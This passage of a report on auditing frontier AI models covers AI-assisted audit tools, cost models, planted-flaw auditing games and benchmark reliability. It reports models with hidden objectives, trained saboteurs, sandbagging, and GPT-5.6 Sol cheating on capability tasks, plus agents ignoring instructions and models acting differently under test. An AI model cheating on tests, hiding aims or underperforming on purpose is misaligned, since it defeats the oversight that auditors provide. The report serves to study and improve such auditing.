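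Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents used less than half their budget for AI models and stopped hours early, with papers that fell short of their own standards. They ignored explicit instructions about how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Other AI tools reviewed the drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. So an audit firm might usefully have AI critique its draft report, as long as a person decides how to respond.

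The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, although GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same weaknesses when it worked on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and newer models, and those models may well do better. Auditing is also more structured than research. If auditors agree on a standard for how many attempts a test needs and what counts as a pass, a tool will have fewer judgements to get wrong.

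### Success rates for work that has to be right

A tool can succeed at most tasks and still be too unreliable for an audit. METR measures what models can do by the length of task they complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon and publishes it for success rates of 50% and 80%. People usually quote the 50% horizon, but the 80% horizon is shorter and more relevant to auditors.

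A simple model shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Suppose a tool is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*). A tool with a 50% horizon of eight hours would then have these horizons:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | about 2 hours 35 minutes |
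| 95% | about 35 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 minutes |

These figures depend on the assumption about errors, and real tools may not follow the curve. Some tools fail at a particular kind of task however short it is, for instance because they misread a certain type of log. Dividing that work into smaller pieces won't help much.

These failures matter more when they are hard to notice. If a tool writes a test program that crashes, the auditor knows at once and can tell it to try again, so even a 50% success rate may save a lot of time. But if the tool overlooks the one transcript in which a model hid its actions, its summary will look the same as a correct one. Longer audits are more likely to contain such mistakes. If an audit has fifty independent findings and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 60%.

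Auditors can tolerate some mistakes, as financial auditors do when they ignore errors too small to affect the accounts. They could also have a second tool repeat the work, though this helps less if both tools run on similar models and miss the same problems. A person will probably want to see the underlying evidence for a finding that could decide whether a model is released.

### Signing the opinion

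AI tools can draft most of an audit report, check its figures and adapt it for different readers, but a person or firm still has to sign it. The signature is a promise to stand behind the conclusion, and it is useful to outsiders partly because the signatory has something to lose. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want a body that could take away an auditor's accreditation for poor work. That threat can't deter software, so the firm that used the software would have to be held responsible.

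The last stage also involves bargaining with the company. METR worked with OpenAI on how to describe the material that OpenAI wanted to keep confidential. METR also admits that it worried its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls, although it stands by its conclusions. Someone has to decide how far to give way and be able to defend the decision afterwards. Negotiating takes far fewer hours than reading transcripts, so leaving it to people adds little to the cost.

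### What the tools could save

The saving depends on how much of the work goes to the tools and how much checking their results need. The new cost of an audit as a fraction of the old cost is:

new cost / old cost = (1 − *s*) + *s*(1/*k* + *r*)

Here *s* is the share of the old cost spent on work the tools now do, *k* is the factor by which the tools cut the cost of that work, and *r* is the cost of checking the tools' results, as a share of what the same work used to cost. The first term is the cost of the work people still do in the old way, and the second is the cost of running the tools and checking their results.

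Suppose AI tools take over work that makes up 60% of an audit's cost. The tools do that work for 10% of what it used to cost, and checking it costs another 20%. The audit then costs 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.58 of what it did before, a saving of 42%. The inputs here and in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Case | *s* | *k* | *r* | New cost / old cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
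| Tools cost nothing | 0.6 | no limit | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Tools do less of the work | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| Results need more checking | 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Tools do nearly everything | 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| Tools do nearly everything, with more checking | 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Even free tools would lower the cost only from 0.58 to 0.52, because most of the remaining cost is for work that people still do, and most of the rest is for checking results. A firm would gain more by checking results faster, for example with tools that link each finding to the passage it came from.

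Giving more work to the tools doesn't always save money either. In the table, an audit in which tools do 90% of the work and need heavy checking costs more than one in which they do 60% and need light checking. A task is worth handing over only if 1/*k* + *r* is less than 1. With *k* at 10, the saving disappears once checking costs 90% as much as doing the work by hand. Checking the results of standard behaviour tests probably costs much less than that, but checking a decision about whether a developer's evidence is complete may not, since the checker would have to redo most of the reasoning.

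In the starting case, the hypothetical firm with fixed costs of $2 million a year would see its variable cost per audit fall from $400,000 to $232,000. If it did ten audits a year, its average cost per audit would fall by 28%, from $600,000 to $432,000. With two audits a year, the average would fall by only 12%, from $1.4 million to about $1.23 million. If shared tools such as Petri also saved the firm $500,000 a year in fixed costs, the average would be $382,000 with ten audits and $982,000 with two.

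The formula assumes that the auditor does the same audit as before at a lower cost. METR's team instead used AI to examine evidence that it couldn't otherwise have read in the time available. If clients come to expect such coverage, auditors may spend much of what they save on reading more, and a new firm would need enough computing power to keep up.

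## How far AI-assisted verification can be trusted

Researchers can measure how well an auditing tool works by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the tool finds it. In experiments since 2025, auditing agents have found some planted flaws almost every time and others hardly ever. The agents are useful for searching for flaws, but if an agent working alone finds nothing, that isn't good evidence that the model is safe.

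### Planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams of people a model whose hidden aim was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of the teams found the aim.

Researchers can measure how often an AI agent succeeds at such a game because they can restart the agent as many times as they like, whereas people know the answer after playing once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that the company tested in 2025. The first, an investigator, audited the same model as the human teams and found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate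 rose to 42%.

Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent, so the 42% figure may overstate the agent's ability. The agent also relied on tools that examine a model's internals and search its training data, and an outside auditor with only black-box access would have neither.

Anthropic's second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. Researchers instructed ten models to behave in particular ways and ran the agent five times on each, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. In 88% of runs, the agent's tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it, but it had trouble with subtle behaviours such as self-promotion. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review many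 transcripts to identify them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger experiment. They trained 14 behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, giving 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for about 11,600 runs. The agent ended each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

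| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue raw text | about 35% |
| The same tool, with a second AI model writing many varied inputs for it | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

Several tools made no difference or did harm. The agent never used the raw-text tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it read summaries of Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when it had only chat. An audit firm that buys a tool because it does well when tested alone may get very little from it when an agent runs the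 audit.

The right tool could also greatly improve an agent's results. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed. With a tool that made the model write the user's next message, the agent saw it repeatedly invent users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then knew what to test, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

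The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles a future frontier model with a real flaw. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. But the agent was allowed ten guesses per run, which is generous because a real auditor would have to follow up the nine wrong ones.

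A follow-up, *How to train your model organism* (2026), planted biases in models for clinical use. The agent found biases about race most often and age least often. It did much better on models that stated their bias (the correlation was 0.79). An auditor who practises only on such models will therefore overestimate the chances of finding biases that models don't state.

The best result so far came from a person and an agent together. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who does the same job for real releases, then had two hours to judge the models and got all five right.

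The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two and nearly always scored them correctly, but it lost these examples when it combined thousands of transcripts into a summary. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The case was easy in that the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, but unusually hard in that even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

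Before an audit firm relies on an AI tool, it can mix models or transcripts with known flaws into the material the tool reviews and count how many of those flaws the tool finds. The count is only a guide to how well the tool finds similar flaws, so the firm needs to plant a wide variety.

### AI judges and human experts

Most of these tools rely on an AI judge to decide whether a transcript shows bad behaviour. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its labels with those of people, and often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

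κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with one another about whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. Six people checked 90 responses. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76).

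AI judges can do better on narrower questions. In *STALE* (2026), a judge that only had to mark answers right or wrong matched human labels on 95.8% of 240 responses. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used a judge to classify the mistakes of AI agents working in teams. The judge's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 against the majority view of four experts, depending on the kind of mistake.

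Long records are harder for AI tools to check. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators and several AI judges assessed 200 cases of coding agents at work. The AI judges did well on concrete questions, such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. Frontier audits involve a lot of this tracking.

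Agreement with human experts can also be a misleading measure when bad behaviour is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that passes every transcript will agree with the experts 99.99% of the time. An auditor needs to know what share of the harmful transcripts the judge catches and what share of the harmless ones it flags. Judges differ in which mistake they make more often. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, three of four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms.

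*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested an AI auditor on short programs written by another company's model. All the programs had passed the tests that the auditor could see, but some failed a hidden set. After eight readings of each program, the auditor had flagged 30% of the defective ones and 16% of the correct ones. The defects were hard to spot, since the visible tests had already missed them.

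It may not have been fair to expect Dong's auditors to catch many of the defects they missed. Three families of AI auditor all missed the same 57 defective programs, and two AI raters later judged that in 44 of these the written specification didn't make clear what the program should do. An auditor that checks a developer against a vaguely worded safety policy will have the same problem. The auditor's own instructions also mattered. Adding one sentence that told it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of flags on 56 defective programs from 10 to 25.

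Sometimes an AI judge detects a problem but the verification system doesn't report it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's chatbot for ordering food and drink. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, but the automatic check passed every conversation. In a larger set, the AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. It had no category for most of them, so it filed nearly all the notes about orders and shopping carts under "brand voice". The pass/fail check also didn't use the judge's scores. These problems are easy to fix in this system by adding the missing categories and connecting the judge to the check.

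AI auditors have done better at detecting blatant misconduct. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave auditing agents five records in which an AI agent was known to have gamed its evaluation. Auditors from three model families caught all five, and human reviewers agreed with their reports. But five cases is a small test, and a tool that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about one time in twenty.

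### Looking for rare harms

False alarms take up a lot of reviewers' time when an auditor searches a large archive. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, with a tool that detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The tool will flag 90 harmful transcripts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged transcript in 112 will be harmful. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks.

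Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the reading time to about 91 hours. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would find nine more harmful transcripts but save no time. An auditor short of staff can also have the tool rank the flags by severity and read the most severe first, as Bowman did, though this helps only if the tool ranks well.

The ten harmful transcripts that the tool missed are a harder problem because they are among almost 990,000 that it didn't flag. If a person reads a random 1,000 of those, which takes about 83 hours, the chance of finding any of the ten is about 1%. Having people re-check a random sample therefore works well for finding common mistakes but poorly for rare ones.

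Planted cases are a better way to measure the tool's detection rate. If the auditor mixes in 100 transcripts it knows to be harmful and the tool flags 90, the true detection rate for that kind of harm is probably between 83% and 94%, and the auditor can report that range.

### Errors that checkers share

A second AI judge seems an obvious way to reduce false alarms, but two judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far they do. They had judges pick the better of two answers and compared the picks with trusted labels. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then in statistical terms they are worth about this many independent judges:

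effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The ten judges in the main set had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were individually far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. On a second set of examples, about safety, the three models' accuracy fell to 71% and their errors overlapped slightly more.

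The effect on the screening example is large. Suppose the auditor now reads a transcript only if two judges flag it, and each judge still detects 90% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The chance that both wrongly flag the same harmless transcript is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is 1% and ρ is the correlation between the judges' false alarms.

| Screening method | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Hours of reading |
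|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 9,999 | 841 |
| Two judges, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 15 |
| Two judges, errors correlated at 0.56 | 86 | 5,643 | 477 |

The 0.56 figure comes from a different task, so the last row is only an illustration. But a firm that budgeted 15 hours and needed 477 would be in serious trouble.

Having the developer's own model do the checking is probably the worst arrangement. METR's team largely did this when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of OpenAI's agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes. In Dong's study of scientific code, the model that wrote the programs caught about 26% of the defective ones, while another company's model caught about 73%. The model checking its own work raised half as many false alarms, so part of the gap may come from a higher threshold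 for flagging programs. The two models also ran with different settings.

Hossain and colleagues, however, found that on their main dataset, frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from one company did. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models get more capable, whoever makes them. Using another company's model is still sensible because it removes an obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor shouldn't treat the result as an independent opinion.

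When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the group was worth 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Majority votes from three frontier models alone were still slightly more accurate. The researchers recommend having people label a small trusted sample first, then using it to learn which judges fail together and how to combine their votes.

Checkers differ more when different people also design the tests. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic reported learning about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. As competitors, the two companies aren't neutral auditors, but they had separate staff, methods and tools.

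### Models that behave differently when tested

If a model behaves better or performs worse because it can tell that it is being tested, reading the transcripts more carefully won't help.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a test of human auditors by UK AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The second team classified only one model correctly, because it missed one underperforming model and flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The auditors were people with good tools, so the difficulty isn't limited to AI auditors.

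In the game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring out its full ability. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, so the method didn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the score after training without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. The auditor needs permission to train the model and a question with a known right answer. The method may also work less well on a model that starts sandbagging on its own than on one that researchers trained to do so.

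Tests of whether a model behaves well have no fix as simple as the one for tests of ability. More realistic tests help, and an auditor can compare test results with logs of real use.

### Records that leave something out

A document review can miss false records as well as absent ones, if the false records all agree with one another.

Dong tested this with scientific results. A simple program, with no AI in it, compared each reported number with the results file and the log of the run. It caught all 49 cases in which these disagreed, but none of the 25 in which someone had made the same false change in all three places. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, though its stated reason was unsound in two of the 23. In a related test on faulty datasets, a program found 92 of 140 faults, an AI auditor found 65, and the two together found 112, so each caught faults the other missed. Both kinds of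 check are cheap.

Repeating the work, which auditors call re-performance, is a better defence against false records that agree with each other. A second auditor starts from the model and the test code, runs the test on its own computers and compares the result with the developer's. If someone has changed the log, the report and the results file to match, the new result will still differ. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be traceable and reproducible, which would make re-performance practical. It costs the most when tests need a lot of computing power, so an auditor might repeat only the few results that a conclusion depends on.

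Re-performing a developer's tests won't reveal any that the developer left out, so the auditor still needs records that the developer didn't select, such as computing logs.

### Results that depend on a scoring rule

Even with complete records and honest tools, a result can depend on a choice that the evidence doesn't settle. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on many of the tasks, which means it got a passing score without doing the work as intended. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

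| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, and METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. On the standard rule, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

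Each rule measures something somewhat different. Counting cheating as failure shows how much honest work the model did, but it may badly understate what the model could do, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it properly. Leaving the attempts out is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. An AI tool could calculate all three figures in seconds, but somebody still has to decide which one suits the question, and a developer that wants to look cautious or impressive has a reason to prefer one of them.

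An auditor can reduce disputes over its conclusion by fixing the scoring rule in advance and publishing any alternative rules that would change the conclusion. It could also give the raw records to a second auditor and ask for a separate judgement before sharing its own. If two competent auditors choose different rules, readers should know that.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Auditors often borrow public benchmarks, and some of the most widely used contain many mistakes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks that human reviewers approved. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop using the benchmark, partly because models had probably seen the tasks in training. OpenAI had also checked 138 tasks that one of its models didn't solve consistently. It found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of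 59.4% of them, according to a summary by Useful Machines. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. It later withdrew that recommendation too, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, to address errors in 42% of them.

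Such errors can raise or lower a score. An unsolvable task makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is, while a test that accepts half-finished work makes it look stronger. The second kind seems harder for AI tools to spot. When OpenAI had AI agents investigate the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and engineers review them, the engineers flagged 9.4% of tasks for tests that checked too little and the agents flagged 4.1%, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

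People miss errors too. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the official solution to a biology question silently dropped two samples that the question never mentioned. All five AI models that checked the solution caught this, but the human experts had not. When Dong read the flags that his AI auditor had raised on supposedly clean results and data, he found that some of the apparent false alarms pointed to real defects he had introduced by accident.

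An auditor should therefore have both AI tools and people check a benchmark before relying on it, and should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures. This is tedious, but auditors could share the cost, since the same benchmark can be used in many audits.

### What financial auditors do about AI tools

Accounting firms have used automated tools for longer, and their regulators have mostly kept the responsibility with the auditor. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) amended its evidence standards in 2024 to cover software that analyses a client's data. An auditor must consider whether electronic information passed on by the client is reliable and investigate the items the analysis flags. When PCAOB staff asked firms about generative AI that year, the firms said that people remained responsible for work done with it.

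In 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on using AI in audits and on what to document, along with a review of how the six largest firms approve automated tools. The FRC found that the firms had procedures for approving a tool before staff used it but didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Auditors of AI developers could easily do better, because they can plant a flaw in a model and see whether their tools find it. Financial auditors can hardly run the equivalent test, which would mean planting a fraud in a client's accounts.

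An established firm's name on a report doesn't guarantee that somebody has checked it. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a review it had written for the Australian government. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher who knew the field spotted the errors. Deloitte had used a generative AI model for some of the work, and disclosed this only in the corrected version. The government department said that the corrections didn't change the report's findings, but a client who finds a fictitious reference has reason to doubt that the rest was checked. Checking that each cited source exists is among the easiest checks to automate, and it doesn't need an AI model's judgement.

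## What testing a frontier model costs

Testers of a frontier model pay for computing power, test material, specialist staff and data on how well people do the same tasks. AI of any given ability gets much cheaper every year, but the newest models cost more to test than earlier ones did because they use far more computing power and need harder tests.

### Computing power

AI companies usually charge by the token, so the computing bill for a test is roughly:

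bill = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Testing can cost more even when the price per token falls, if the number of tokens used grows faster. Newer models often write more reasoning before they answer. Testers also set longer tasks, because the models have mastered the short ones, and repeat each task because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four attempts at each problem in a set of unsolved mathematics problems, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt. If a million tokens cost $20, a problem would cost up to $80. If the price then halved but each attempt needed ten million tokens, the problem would cost $400.

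*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: one of hard science questions, one of competition mathematics and one of programming tasks. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

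Both ranges are rough. For the science questions, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly fall in price runs from a factor of 2.4 to 11.5. For the programming tasks, it runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price of a given score may not have fallen at all. The sample of record-setting models has only five to seven data points per benchmark. The study also left out newer tests in which a model uses tools to work through a long task, and Gundlach and colleagues say these are becoming prohibitively expensive.

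An auditor has to test the newest model, so it pays the rising cost of testing, but an AI judge that scores the transcripts may need only last year's level of ability, which gets cheaper. Suppose a firm spends $10,000 on running a test and $10,000 on the judge. If both trends held for a year, the test would cost $30,000 to $180,000 on the new best model, and the judge would cost $1,000 to $2,000. The firm might save more by running the judge on an open-weight model. In November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open-weight.

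An auditor that keeps its testing budget fixed may underrate new models. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions improved at only about half the overall rate when cost was held fixed. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and programming.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, so testing a model once on the full benchmark costs at most 68 × $300 = $20,400. Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any problems, with two solved.

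Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved three more problems, and all attempts together cost more than $220,000. The three new solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, all above the $300 limit.

All the successful attempts together cost at most about $5,100, or just over 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest went on failed attempts, which are expensive because the model keeps working until the money or time runs out. An auditor's most reassuring result, a long series of failures, is therefore also the most expensive. To rule out a 1 in 20 success rate with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 59 failures in a row, which at $300 each would cost up to $17,700 for a single task.

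More attempts can't replace more tasks, either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, and failed every time on another third. Running those tasks again would add little information. METR runs each model six times on each task, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model.

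A single test run can cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, according to Gundlach and colleagues. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run in a METR study of whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model had a budget of up to $10,000 for computing and other running costs. One run for each of the six models could have cost $60,000.

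### Test material and how it wears out

A test is cheapest to score when a computer can check the answer, but somebody still has to write the problem and the checking program. Epoch AI says the main cost of its collection of open mathematics problems is paying mathematicians to do this. The programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch removed two problems from that collection in July 2026 because their programs might not have recognised correct solutions.

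When no program can check an answer, experts have to read it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another mathematics project, First Proof, in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from AI systems, with two or three referees for each. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system. Audits also raise many questions that experts must judge, such as whether a model's plan for an attack would work.

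AI can't yet take over the design of such tests. In METR's latest study of AI capabilities, from November 2026, models had to invent new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some cybersecurity tests may need unpublished software flaws, which can be hard to buy even for a firm with the money. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At that price, the flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million. Canal was giving an estimate for a test he had been asked to build, and he may have had reason to stress the difficulty. The firm might also get only a few uses out of each flaw, because a responsible tester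 would probably want the software's maker to fix it, and later models can learn about the flaw in training once the fix is public.

A cheaper option is to test the model, without internet access, on flaws that became public after its training data ends. The auditor then has to find new flaws for each generation of models and rely on the developer to be truthful about the training data.

Tests also become less useful as models master them. METR finds a model's limit by comparing the tasks it can do with those it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where its limit was. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks.

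Publication can also make a test less useful, because the answers end up in training data. Epoch released its Erdős benchmark on 1 September 2026, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch can leave those problems out when it tests models trained after the solutions appeared, but that leaves at most 51. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic checked 35 groups of METR's tasks and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks. This makes high scores harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that any model had memorised the answers.

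Even a secret test loses some of its value if developers train on similar tasks. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer can write such tasks itself or buy them from a data company. METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's result. Developers have commercial reasons to train models in programming and security, which METR's tasks mostly cover, and the post doesn't accuse them of doing so to improve their scores. But an auditor who sees a higher score may not be able to tell whether the model has become more capable in general.

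Some companies have responded by building their own tests. Cisco made a private benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". If every company builds its own tests, customers will find it hard to compare the results.

### Specialist staff

METR offers salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she could raise the money to make METR many times larger, but there weren't enough suitable people to hire. A Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), puts METR's staff at 35. METR has to compete for staff with the companies it assesses, and it advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

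At the top of that range, one person earns about $9,700 a week. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR recently spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four people on top pay working full time for that long would earn about $426,000, before any spending on computing or test material. The team size is an assumption, and most staff probably earn less than the maximum. Still, the total is more than 20 times the cost of one pass through the Erdős benchmark and falls within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

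Even a largely automated test takes a lot of staff time. The 1,000 or so runs behind a METR time horizon could in principle be done in about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to set up access to the model and find the tools and instructions that bring out its best performance. They then restart runs that break, look for cheating and have several people review the suspicious cases. Faster computers would shorten only part of this process.

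Extra funding may add few specialists in the short run. If several new audit firms hire at once, they may mostly bid up the pay of people who already work in the field. In Irwin (2026), *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, says that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", but she doesn't think the shortage is insurmountable.

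Hiring may be less of a problem for other auditors than it is for METR. METR looks for people who could get jobs at the leading AI companies, but a firm that mainly reviews access controls and release procedures could hire from the much larger pool of security auditors.

### Human comparison data

Some audit conclusions depend on how a model compares with people. To check a developer's claim that its model can't yet do a month of a researcher's work, an auditor needs tasks that are known to take a researcher about a month. An auditor testing only whether a model can break into a particular server doesn't need to know how long the task would take a person.

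METR times its tasks by paying professionals in software, machine learning and security, who have about five years of experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. METR thinks these times are probably longer than experts would need at work, because the contractors lack the background knowledge that an employee would have.

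Long tasks are expensive to time in this way, and METR has timed few of them. Its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which were at least eight hours long. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). It wrote in its progress report for February 2026 that it had to build "much longer tasks" as models improved. METR added some longer tasks in the November study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but Newsroom America describes the human times for those tasks as estimates.

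The cost of timing one task is roughly:

cost = (*n* / *p*) × *h* × *w*

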